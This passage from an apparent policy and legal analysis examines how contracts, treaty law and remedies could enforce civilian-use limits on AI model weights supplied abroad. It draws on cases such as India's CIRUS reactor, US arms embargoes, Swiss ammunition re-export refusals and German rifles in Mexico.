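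People outside a contract can enforce a clause only if it makes a promise that benefits them. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and several other countries sued Wal-Mart, claiming it had failed to protect them. Wal-Mart's contracts required its suppliers to follow local labour laws and let Wal-Mart inspect their factories. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, rejected the claim because Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised anyone that it would. For the same reason, a developer's right to audit a foreign customer would not give injured people a claim unless the developer also promised to use it.

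A developer that gave its model away has trouble showing that a breach cost it money. Injured people suing under a good clause wouldn't have this problem, because losing a leg or a house is an obvious loss. They would still have to prove that the forbidden use caused their loss. Even Anthropic's chief executive didn't know exactly how Claude had been used in the strike on Minab, and a victim's family would have known far less.

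They would also have to know that the clause exists, but supply contracts with defence ministries are often secret. The parties could publish that one clause without revealing the rest of the contract.

The supplying state is better placed to use such a clause, because it can require the developer to send it a copy of the contract. It may already be able to punish the company that ships the weights under its export rules, but courts abroad generally won't enforce another country's criminal penalties. With a contract claim, the state can ask a foreign court for something more familiar, such as an order to stop using the model. The judge might still suspect that the state is using the claim to enforce its export controls.

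Naming both also reduces the risk from one of them staying silent. A government may decide that good relations with the recipient state matter more than one misused model, as it may with an extradited prisoner, but the families of the dead don't have to consider those relations.

The developer could undo all this by changing the contract. California law lets a beneficiary enforce a contract only until the parties rescind it, and the English Act generally protects beneficiaries from changes only after they have accepted the term or relied on it. Someone who doesn't yet know they will be injured can't easily do either. The clause should therefore forbid the developer to waive the ban without the supplying state's agreement and preserve the rights of anyone already injured.

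Suppliers may not want to give third parties a right to sue. Commercial contracts often state that only the parties can enforce them, to avoid lawsuits from outsiders. A customer such as a shipping company would probably ask for a lower price, or choose a model under the MIT licence. Governments could make the clause a condition of an export licence, but American courts are wary of private lawsuits based on terms that the government dictates. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court wouldn't let a county sue drug companies for breaking price agreements with the federal government, because the agreements repeated a statute that gave the county no right to sue. A clause that expressly grants the right would be stronger, but a court might examine it closely if the rest of the contract only copied the export rules.

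The clause also binds only those who accepted the contract. The supplying state and the injured families could sue the shipping company for giving its model to the navy, but the navy promised them nothing. They could hold the navy to a promise only if the navy or its government made one.

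## What treaty law gives a supplying state

Although the navy never promised to avoid military use of the route-planning model, its government can agree with the supplying state that nobody will use the model for that purpose. If the navy then does so, it breaches the agreement, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces.

Most of the relevant rules are in two texts. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers how states make, interpret and end treaties. UN records list 119 parties, including China but not the United States or France. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) (the 2001 Articles) covers what a state owes after it breaks an obligation. The Commission is a group of lawyers who draft rules for the UN. Its Articles never became a treaty. The General Assembly only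 took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002).

Courts still rely on both texts, even in disputes involving states outside the Convention. Many of the rules are also customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding. No international court has ruled on a use restriction for model weights, so these rules can only be applied to a model by analogy.

### Treaties and political commitments

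States sometimes make promises that may be sincere but aren't legally binding, often to avoid a vote in parliament or to keep the freedom to change their minds. Lawyers call these political commitments. A state that breaks one may lose trust and future supplies, but it hasn't broken the law, so the supplier has no legal remedy.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever the states call it. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty because they recorded commitments both governments had accepted. A government that wants only a political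 commitment on AI should therefore say so in the text. A supplier that wants a treaty should write that the recipient "shall" prevent military use, not that it "intends" to.

An end-use assurance might bind the recipient state even if the supplying state promised nothing in return. In 1974 the Court held that statements by France's president and ministers had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But those statements were public and clear, and a form that an official signs for a foreign export office may be neither.

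A contract between a developer and a foreign defence ministry isn't a treaty, even if the developer's government helped to arrange it. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain claimed that Iran's contract with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also an agreement with Britain, which had played a part in the negotiations. The International Court of Justice rejected that claim in 1952 and found that it had no power to hear the case.

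### Ending the treaty after a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a state end a treaty because of a material breach, which means either rejecting the treaty altogether or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If two states agree to supply a model on condition that it stays in civilian use, the ban on military use is clearly essential, but a duty to send a report every January may not be. It would therefore help if the drafters listed the essential provisions.

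If the treaty has only two parties, the supplying state may respond to a material breach by terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If it has more parties, they can terminate it only if all except the offender agree. A party that the breach specially affects may still suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. That might happen under a disarmament treaty, where each country gave up a weapon because the others did and can't safely wait for a vote when one rearms. This rule might cover a treaty against using AI to choose targets, but it wouldn't cover one for sharing a medical model among ten health ministries.

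Termination is a poor remedy for a supplier that has already delivered, because it may end the use restriction while the recipient keeps the weights. Under Article 70, termination releases both sides from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the recipient state could argue that its navy may now use the model freely. The supplier would reply that termination doesn't affect obligations created by carrying out the treaty, and that the restriction attached to the weights on delivery. This reply seems stronger if the treaty imposed the restriction for as long as the recipient holds the weights. A careful supplier would avoid the dispute by suspending only its own duties, such as sending updates, or by writing into the treaty that the restriction survives termination.

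The procedure is also slow. The supplier must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and normally wait three months, although it can act sooner in cases of special urgency. If the recipient objects, the two states have twelve months to find a solution, after which either can ask for a five-member conciliation commission. Appointing the members can take four months, and their report another twelve. The supplier could therefore wait more than two years after the objection for a non-binding recommendation about a model that is probably out of date by then. Conciliation isn't available against China, which excluded the article on it when it joined the Convention.

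If a state skips steps when terminating a treaty, the treaty may remain in force. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, complaining that Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia hadn't yet diverted any water, and that the treaty was still in force. A supplying state that terminates because it expects the navy to misuse a model could make the same mistake.

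### Which states may complain

A supplying state can also keep the treaty in force and demand reparation for the breach. Under Article 42 of the 2001 Articles, a state counts as injured if the other state owed the duty to it individually, as is normal in a treaty between two parties. The supplying state doesn't have to prove a financial loss.

If the recipient owed the duty to a group of states, a member of the group is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the others. A country whose port the navy attacked using the model would be specially affected. A distant country in the same group probably wouldn't be, but it may still complain under Article 48 if the duty protects a collective interest of the group. It can demand that the breach stop and that the offender compensate the victims, but it can't claim money for itself.

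Belgium used a similar right against Senegal. Hissène Habré fled to Senegal after ruling Chad from 1982 to 1990. Victims accused his government of torture and mass killing, and some filed complaints in Belgium, which in 2005 asked Senegal to extradite him. Senegal neither extradited him nor put him on trial, so Belgium sued in 2009 under the UN's torture convention, which requires a state either to extradite a suspected torturer or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Senegal objected that none of the victims had been Belgian when the crimes took place.

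In *Obligation to prosecute or extradite (judgment)* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could sue Senegal simply because it was a party to the Convention against Torture. The Court didn't need to decide whether Belgium had a special interest. *Without further delay*, a commentary on the case, explains that all parties to such a treaty have a "common interest in compliance", and applies the same reasoning to the Genocide Convention. Senegal had to begin the process of prosecuting Hissène Habré, Chad's former president, or extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison.

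A treaty that barred the use of AI models in targeting systems to protect potential victims would resemble the torture convention. If the supplying state stayed silent to protect its relations with the recipient, another party could object. This would avoid a weakness of the specialty rule in extradition, under which some courts allow only the surrendering state to object. But a two-party supply agreement has no other party that could object, and a treaty that only protected suppliers' sales would be a poor fit for Article 48.

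A state can also lose its right to complain. Under Article 45 of the 2001 Articles, a state loses a claim if it waives it or if its conduct shows that it has let the claim lapse. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach but treats the treaty as still in operation may lose the right to end the treaty on that ground. If a supplying state discovers the navy's copy in March and sends the next version of the model in June, the recipient has a good argument that the supplier has lost its right to complain.

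Delay alone is less dangerous to a claim. Nauru sued Australia in 1989 over phosphate mining that took place before the island's independence in 1968. The Court let the case proceed, noting that international law sets no specific time limit. A supplying state that learned about the navy from a spy may not want to reveal what it knows, but it can still tell the recipient in writing that it reserves all its rights.

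### Stopping, undoing and paying

A state that is still breaking an obligation must stop, which the 2001 Articles call cessation. The recipient state would therefore have to end its navy's use of the model. If necessary, it would also have to give assurances that it won't repeat the breach.

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. In 1962 the Court told Thailand to return any sculptures it had taken from the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Returning model weights might not restore the earlier situation, because the navy can copy the file before returning it.

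A dispute over seized documents is a closer comparison. In December 2013 Australian agents took papers and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a case against Australia. Timor-Leste asked the Court to order Australia to return the material, destroy every copy and make sure any copies it had passed to others were destroyed too. In March 2014 the Court ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and prevent anyone from using it against Timor-Leste while the case continued. Australia returned the material in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the Court never ruled on whether Australia had to destroy the copies.

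Restitution for model weights would have to resemble what Timor-Leste requested. The recipient would delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions, and try to recover any that had left the country. Under the 2001 Articles, a state is excused from restitution that is materially impossible or whose burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. Neither excuse would cover copies that the navy can find. But officers can't forget target lists they have read, and the navy may have trained a second model on the first model's answers. So a continuing ban on using the model and what the navy made with it would be more useful to the supplier than the return of the file.

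Where restitution falls short, the recipient must pay compensation for damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits if the supplier can prove them. The supplying state may have little to claim. Its developer may have lost a fee for a military version, while the people the navy harmed are probably citizens of another country. International law doesn't normally allow punitive damages, so if the parties wanted a stronger deterrent, the treaty would have to fix a sum for each breach. The supplier can also ask for satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

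### Countermeasures

If the recipient state refuses to comply, the supplying state may take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations to the recipient to pressure it into complying.

In 1978 the American airline Pan Am wanted to move Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London. France thought its aviation agreement with the United States didn't allow this, and French police surrounded one of the planes in Paris and wouldn't let the passengers off. The United States prepared to ban certain Air France flights to Los Angeles, and the two governments then agreed to arbitration. The tribunal found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

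The 2001 Articles require the injured state to ask for compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It must end when the other state complies, and it can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Czechoslovakia failed the proportionality test in the Danube dispute when it diverted most of the river into its own canal.

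Unless a treaty obliges it to provide the next model, a supplying state can lawfully refuse to do so without relying on countermeasures, though the refusal is unfriendly. Countermeasures matter when the state wants to withhold something it has promised, such as updates, chips, or landing rights for the recipient's airline.

The supplying state might also want to break into the navy's computers and delete the weights. This would normally violate the recipient's sovereignty, so the supplier would have to defend it as a countermeasure. The deletion would be reversible, because the supplier still has the original and could send another copy the next day. A harder problem is that deleting a model during a war could get people killed if air defences depend on it. A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong about the facts, so if the navy never used the model, only the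 supplier would have broken the law.

These powers belong to injured states. The Commission left open whether states that complain to protect a collective interest, as Belgium did, may also take countermeasures.

### Private firms, third states and shared models

If the shipping company gives its copy to a private arms manufacturer rather than the navy, the recipient state isn't automatically responsible for what the manufacturer does. Under Articles 8 and 11 of the 2001 Articles, a private act counts as the state's own if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it.

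After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's responsibility once Ayatollah Khomeini and the government endorsed it. The court also found that Iran had breached a separate duty to protect the embassy, whoever attacked it. A supply treaty could include a similar duty to prevent, investigate and punish forbidden uses by anyone in the recipient state. The supplier then wouldn't have to prove that officials were behind a forbidden use. Recipients would probably accept a duty to take reasonable steps more readily than a guarantee that no forbidden use will occur, but a government that honestly knew nothing of the use might then have a defence.

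Retransfer to another country is harder to deal with because treaties have their own version of privity. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. If the recipient passes the model to an ally, the supplying state can complain about the recipient but not the ally.

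The 2001 Articles make a state responsible for knowingly helping another to break the law, but only if the act would also have been unlawful if the helper had done it. The ally never agreed to the limits on the model, so this rule doesn't apply to it. The supplier can't take countermeasures against the ally either. It should therefore insist that nobody transfers the weights abroad until the new holder's government has accepted the same limits in writing.

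A treaty can give rights to states that are not parties to it more easily than it can impose duties on them. Under Article 36, the parties can grant a right to a third state, or to all states, which are presumed to agree unless they indicate otherwise. The supplier and recipient could therefore let neighbouring countries complain about military use without asking them to sign anything. This resembles naming third-party beneficiaries in a contract, but Article 36 covers only states, so it gives no rights to the families of people the navy kills.

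A model may also come from several countries. Suppose a Canadian company trains a general model, a Japanese laboratory fine-tunes it for shipping, and Japan supplies the result under a treaty with the recipient. Canada's contribution gives it no claim under a treaty it didn't join. If the recipient makes the same promise to both countries, Article 46 of the 2001 Articles lets each claim separately, so Canada's complaint shouldn't end if Japan forgives a breach. But one supplier could then demand that the recipient delete the model while the other offers to update it. The suppliers would do better to agree in advance on who can approve a new use.

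### When a state takes up its company's claim

The developer can't bring these claims because they belong to states. But its government can take up the developer's own grievance through diplomatic protection, which covers injuries that one state unlawfully causes to another state's citizens or companies.

When a government brings a claim for an injured person, it asserts "its own right", according to the traditional theory quoted in a United Nations report. Critics object that the claim belongs to the injured person, since damages depend on that person's loss. According to the report, these critics confuse two kinds of rule. A person can hold the right not to lose property without compensation, while the state holds the separate right to complain internationally when someone violates that right. A developer's government therefore decides whether to bring the claim and when to settle.

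The government that can bring a claim on a company's behalf is normally that of the country where the company is incorporated. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected a Belgian claim against Spain over Barcelona Traction, an electricity company with mostly Belgian shareholders, because the company was Canadian. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* allow shareholders' governments to act when a state directly injures the shareholders' own rights, but a fall in the value of their shares usually isn't enough.

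The developer must also sue in the navy's own country first, where the evidence may be secret, unless the courts there offer no reasonable chance of an effective remedy. Its government must show a breach of international law, and breaking a licence usually isn't one. Diplomatic protection would help more if the recipient state seized a developer's secret weights without paying for them. A supplying state with its own treaty can avoid most of these obstacles because it can complain about its own injury.

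### Why a court needs consent

No international court can hear a claim against a state that hasn't accepted its jurisdiction. States can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction by agreement for a single dispute, by a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force.

Belgium was able to sue Senegal at the International Court of Justice because the torture convention lets either side go to the Court if negotiations fail and they can't organise an arbitration within six months. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)*, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction over Belgium's other claim, which concerned crimes under customary law, because the two states had no dispute about that when Belgium sued.

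The importance of a rule doesn't remove the need for a state's consent either. In 1991, Portugal sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over an agreement with Indonesia to exploit oil off East Timor, which Indonesia was occupying. The Court accepted in 1995 that the people of East Timor had a right to self-determination that every state must respect. It still refused to decide the case, because it would have had to rule on whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia hadn't consented to its jurisdiction. A supplying state could face the same obstacle if it sued the recipient for helping an ally carry out an unlawful attack with the model and the ally hadn't consented.

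### What a complaint clause would need

The parties can replace many of these default rules with their own, because Article 60 preserves any provisions on breach in the treaty itself. A breach clause should first require the recipient to report a leak, a new user or a new purpose within days. It should also provide that a supplier doesn't lose its right to complain by staying silent while it investigates.

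The two governments would then consult, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks, because otherwise the recipient could prolong the talks while the navy continued to use the model.

Inspection will be the hardest part to negotiate. Inspectors would want to see the machines' logs and question the suspect system to test where it came from. A defence ministry may accept neutral inspectors more readily than the supplier's own. The treaty could presume a breach if the recipient refuses access, an idea borrowed from the American chip rule of November 2026. Under the Vienna Convention, the recipient couldn't cite its own secrecy laws to justify breaking a promise to admit inspectors.

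The supplier also needs a right to suspend updates, technical help and new deliveries as soon as it has good evidence of a breach, without waiting three months. The clause should say that the ban on military use continues during the suspension and after the treaty ends. The recipient will probably ask for an exception for hospitals and other civilian users who did nothing wrong.

The treaty could send disputes to an arbitration panel that can order a temporary halt while it hears the case. If one side refuses to choose an arbitrator, a neutral party should appoint one, because otherwise that side could block the process. The parties could instead name the International Court of Justice, which noted in Habré's case that its judgments are final and binding. But if the losing state refuses to comply, the winner can turn only to the UN Security Council for enforcement, where the United States,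 China, France, Russia and Britain each have a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to obey a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. If a supplier deals with any of these five countries, the treaty should specify what the supplier may withhold if the recipient ignores a ruling.

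## What happened when reactors and weapons were used against supply terms

Governments have sold reactors and weapons on conditions for decades, and some buyers have broken those conditions. Suppliers rarely took these disputes to an international court. They protested, held back the next delivery, or decided that good relations with the buyer mattered more than enforcing the terms. The results depended heavily on what the buyer still needed from the supplier.

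### India's reactor and the word "peaceful"

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, CIRUS, as foreign aid. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, according to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's record of the agreement. The United States supplied the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on ordinary uranium, and obtained a similar promise from India. The reactor cost about $17 million. Canada's share was $9.5 million, according to CCNR (1996), a Canadian anti-nuclear group.

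A reactor that burns uranium also produces plutonium. A chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and it can then serve as the core of a bomb. Firstpost reports that Canadian experts told American diplomats India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year this way, enough for about two simple bombs.

The checks were weak. India's atomic energy commission kept the records and inspected itself for fuel that Canada supplied, although Canada could ask for a joint audit. A US diplomatic cable in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974) cites a 1972 opinion by Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

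Both suppliers foresaw the dispute. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Canadian officials had become worried by 1968 and that India insisted on its freedom to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. American engineers were then testing such explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Even so, the United States told India in writing in 1970 that it would not regard an explosive as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned in 1971 that an explosion would make his country reconsider its nuclear cooperation. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case.

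On May 18, 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada answered that a peaceful device and a bomb were the same thing, and suspended nuclear cooperation within days. Martin writes in a background note that the two countries then negotiated over stricter safeguards until May 1976, when Canada formally ended the cooperation.

The United States had the same grounds for complaint but did much less. In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). In public, the US government played down the role of its heavy water.

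India's position was weak by 1974 because it knew how both suppliers interpreted the promise. But they had explained their interpretation only after delivering the reactor and the heavy water, and India had never accepted it. A supplier of model weights could face the same dispute over the meaning of "civilian use" or "defensive use". If it defines the term two years after sending the weights, the recipient can say the definition is only the supplier's opinion.

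Canada's response hurt India's civilian nuclear programme more than it hurt CIRUS, which kept running until 2010. Canadian engineers had been helping to build a second power reactor in Rajasthan, and India had to finish it late and without them. India's main weakness was its need for heavy water. *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) points out that most Indian reactors still needed heavy water twelve years after the test. The Soviet Union had sold India some in the meantime.

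### Consent and return rights after 1974

India's 1974 nuclear test led the main nuclear exporters to stop competing for sales by offering looser conditions. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions, and the group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada had already announced that future customers must promise not to make any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it, and accept inspections for as long as they had the equipment.

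Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which requires new American supply agreements to contain several promises missing from the CIRUS deal. The buyer needs American consent before it passes on the material or reprocesses used fuel to extract plutonium. If a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons explodes a device or abandons international inspections, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

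The return right also covers nuclear material that the buyer produces with the supplied equipment. India made the plutonium for its bomb in a reactor that Canada had supplied. A treaty on model weights would need a similar rule for whatever the recipient makes with the model.

A reactor is hard to return once it has been built, because it is radioactive, weighs thousands of tonnes and is fixed in the ground. No supplier is known to have recovered one under these clauses. The clauses are useful mainly because they settle whether the buyer may keep the equipment and attach a consequence to breaking the promise. Model weights would be physically easy to return, but the supplier would lose most of the benefit because the navy would keep its copy.

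Withholding fuel was a more practical threat, although it depended on suppliers staying united. The United States had promised to fuel two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. Under the 1978 Act, it could continue only if India opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors or the United States granted a special waiver. India refused to open its sites and complained that the United States was now breaking an agreement. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by letting France supply the fuel.

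India remembered this when it negotiated a new agreement with the United States, signed in 2008. The Americans kept a right of return, but they must pay fair market value for anything they take back and consider the effect on India's electricity supply. They also agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve to protect its reactors against another interruption. A state that has been cut off once will concede a lot to avoid being harmed that way again, and a defence ministry buying a foreign model would probably ask for similar terms.

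### American weapons in Cyprus and Lebanon

The United States attaches conditions to every weapon it supplies to a foreign government. Under the Arms Export Control Act, buyers may use American arms only for purposes such as internal security, legitimate self-defense and United Nations operations. They need the president's consent to use the weapons for anything else or to pass them to another country. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* notes that the Act doesn't define "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense". The president or Congress therefore has to decide what these terms mean each time.

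If the president learns that a buyer "may" have committed a substantial violation, he must tell Congress promptly. If the president or Congress formally finds that the violation happened, the buyer loses American credit, new sales, and deliveries of weapons it has already ordered. The president can let cash sales and deliveries continue for security reasons, unless Congress made the finding. Neither the president nor Congress made such a finding between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and the Research Service's study in 2012.

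The toughest American response came before that rewrite. Turkey had promised in 1947 to respect limits on the use of American equipment. In July 1974 it used that equipment to invade Cyprus, saying that the treaty guaranteeing the island's independence entitled it to intervene. President Gerald Ford held back major new sales for a few months but let Turkey keep buying spare parts, which are the first supplies an air force runs short of.

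Congress thought this was too gentle and imposed an embargo on sales, aid and deliveries. Ford used waivers to delay it, so it took full effect only in February 1975. That July, Turkey took control of American military installations on its territory. Congress partly lifted the embargo in October, and President Jimmy Carter ended it in September 1978.

The embargo lasted more than three years, degraded the Turkish forces' equipment and strained an important alliance. It didn't make Turkey withdraw from Cyprus, where its troops remain. Turkey also began building up its own arms industry so that a later embargo would hurt less.

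In a 1952 agreement, Israel promised to use American equipment only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security. During its 1982 invasion of Lebanon, Israel reportedly dropped American cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, on civilians. Israel said it had aimed at military targets. On July 15 the Reagan administration concluded that Israel "may" have broken the agreement. Four days later, the administration stopped new exports of cluster bombs to Israel, and the ban lasted until November 1988.

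The ban was reasonable in that it withheld the weapon at issue and did not affect the rest of the alliance. But it applied only to future exports, so Israel could keep the bombs it already had. In 2006 Israel again used cluster munitions in Lebanon, including some it had made itself, and the State Department again told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreements.

Other suspensions were shorter. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the United States held back 14 F-16 fighters and two F-15s, and released them all by the end of the summer. It suspended certain deliveries to Argentina in April 1982 because Argentina had used American equipment to occupy the Falkland Islands, and resumed them in September, after Britain had retaken the islands. After Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Ford administration stopped issuing new contracts but continued to deliver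 equipment already on order. It resumed sales the following July, while Indonesia still occupied East Timor.

Enforcement depended a good deal on who complained. The Turkish embargo happened because Congress could act against the president's wishes. People in Beirut or Dili, East Timor's capital, had no such power and needed somebody in Washington to take an interest. The all-or-nothing penalty probably also discouraged formal findings, since a president may want to punish one misuse of cluster bombs without stopping every arms delivery to an ally. A treaty on model weights should therefore offer smaller penalties, such as withholding updates for the misused version.

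### What American end-use checks find

The United States also monitors weapons after delivery. For sensitive items, staff at American embassies visit the buyer's storage sites once a year and check the serial numbers. One official told auditors that he inspected the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, looked at the missile for signs of tampering. For ordinary equipment, the staff only have to make one check every three months, usually while visiting for another reason.

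GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined what happens when these checks find a problem. The Pentagon's list of possible violations had 158 entries in February 2025, most reported since 2019. Fifty-three entries were still open, and the State Department had known about 23 of them for more than three years.

The State Department had told Congress about only three violations since 2019, and judged none of them substantial. Two involved American vehicles in the hands of a hostile armed group, and the report on the second took 30 weeks to reach Congress. For most of the other incidents, the department couldn't show that it had considered whether to report them. When the auditors asked about a military vehicle that had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation in 2020, the official responsible couldn't remember the case.

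GAO also looked closely at incidents involving 12 buyers. While those incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those governments. The officials often had no way of knowing what the investigators had found, which weakened the threat to withhold future sales, supposed to be the supplier's strongest means of enforcing its terms. In one case outside this group, the State Department did pause aid to a country because of an unauthorised transfer.

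The figures are a poor guide to how often buyers break their promises. Inspectors can report only what they see, and one defence official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices, to avoid upsetting the host government. News or social media revealed 12 of the listed incidents, and the buyers themselves reported 15.

GAO found in 2022, and repeated in 2025, that the monitoring wasn't designed to detect whether a buyer was using equipment for a forbidden purpose. It mainly checks that the equipment is still there and properly locked up. This is the most worrying finding for model weights, because a supplier that copied this system for AI could confirm every year that a shipping company still had its model in a secure building, without learning that a navy was using another copy to choose targets.

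A complaint about suspected misuse can fail if the supply terms are vague. In one of the 12 cases, officials suspected a buyer was flying an American aircraft for an unauthorised purpose. The State Department decided there was no violation because the sales document was unclear about what the aircraft was for.

### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine

Switzerland had more success with Germany in 2022, because Germany asked for permission first. Decades earlier, Swiss companies had sold the German army 35-millimetre shells on condition that it didn't re-export them (Euronews, 2022). After Russia's full-scale invasion, Germany gave Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks that fired this ammunition, and asked Switzerland for permission to send about 12,400 rounds with them.

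Switzerland refused on June 3. *Ukraine* (2022), a statement from the Swiss economic affairs office (SECO), gives two reasons. Swiss law barred arms exports to a country in an international armed conflict, and the law of neutrality required Switzerland to treat Russia and Ukraine equally. The government also refused to let Denmark pass on 22 armoured vehicles. When the German defence minister asked again in October, Switzerland refused again, according to the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022).

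Germany kept its promise and didn't send the shells to Ukraine. Switzerland couldn't have stopped the shipment, but Germany had reasons to comply. It buys a lot from Swiss factories, it sells weapons under similar conditions, and openly breaking a written promise to a friendly neighbour would have been embarrassing.

After the refusal, Germany could still buy replacement ammunition. In February 2023 it ordered 300,000 new rounds from Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer that had made much of its medium-calibre ammunition in Switzerland. Rheinmetall's *Made in Germany* (2023) describes how its engineers adapted a shell from another vehicle, built a production line in Germany and kept the Swiss share of the work as small as possible. The first new rounds left for Ukraine about six months after the order. Swissinfo's *German ammunition plant to sidestep Swiss re-export ban* presents the plant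 as a direct response to the refusal.

Rheinmetall later began building a second factory in Germany, costing around €300 million, to make artillery shells. Rheinmetall (2024) promoted it as a way to end dependence on other countries' export permits. Switzerland had won its dispute with Germany over 12,400 rounds, but it lost some of the business that gave it leverage to impose conditions.

The 2022 decision already made a large exception for parts. Swiss companies could keep supplying components to German and Italian arms makers, even if the finished weapon might reach Ukraine, as long as the Swiss parts made up less than half of its value. Suppliers of AI models may face the same question when a customer builds their model into a larger system. A rule based on value would be hard to apply, since a model that selects a warship's targets might be only a small part of the ship's cost.

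### What Swiss voters changed in 2026

Swiss arms companies complained that foreign buyers had started to avoid them. cash.ch's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz darf und soll kein Freipass für Exporte sein* quotes the business federation Economiesuisse, which said that firms had lost orders and been kept out of tenders in Western countries because of the restrictions. But according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*, Swiss arms exports rose by 43% in 2025 after falling for two years, mainly because of sales to Germany.

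Switzerland's parliament voted to loosen the country's arms export law in December 2025. Opponents forced a referendum, and 54.3% of voters approved the change on November 29, 2026. Once it takes effect, Switzerland will be able to sell weapons more easily to 36 mostly Western countries, even if they are at war. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*).

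The rule on re-export will change too. Until then, foreign governments that buy Swiss weapons must sign a promise not to pass them on. Under the new Article 18 of the Assemblée fédérale's *Loi fédérale sur le matériel de guerre* (2026), the Swiss government may demand this promise if foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, but will not normally do so for parts that go into international supply chains. It still has to set a starting date for the new rule, and AWP's *Parmelin zu Waffenexporten* reports that President Guy Parmelin expects to give details in the first half of 2027.

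The vote doesn't release anyone from a promise made before it, as The Insider's *В Швейцарии на референдуме поддержали смягчение ограничений на экспорт оружия* (2026) explains. Germany would therefore still need Swiss consent to send Ukraine the original shells, whereas a country that buys new ones without signing a promise could pass them on. A supplier of model weights that relaxes its terms should say whether the new terms apply to earlier recipients. Otherwise, two navies could have the same model under different rules.

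Switzerland is also checking less. Since 2012 it has been able to reserve the right to inspect exported weapons at the buyer's premises, and the government reported visits to six countries in 2024. Three of them, Malta, Croatia and Cyprus, have since joined a list of trusted countries that are exempt from these inspections, according to the Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026). Under the amended law, a listed country at war may receive Swiss weapons if it doesn't use them in that war, according to the same announcement. Without inspections, Switzerland will have to rely on the buyer's word or press reports to know whether the buyer has complied.

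### German rifles in Mexico

The dispute over the Swiss shells stayed between governments. In Germany, a complaint about rifles in Mexico led to a criminal trial of the people who had exported them.

The arms maker Heckler & Koch sold thousands of G36 assault rifles to Mexico between 2006 and 2009. German officials didn't want the rifles to reach several Mexican states with poor human rights records, including Guerrero and Chiapas. The company's export applications therefore included end-use certificates from the Mexican authorities that named other states as the destination. More than 4,000 of the rifles went to the excluded states anyway. Local police in Guerrero had some of the rifles in September 2014, when 43 students disappeared after police attacked them in Iguala.

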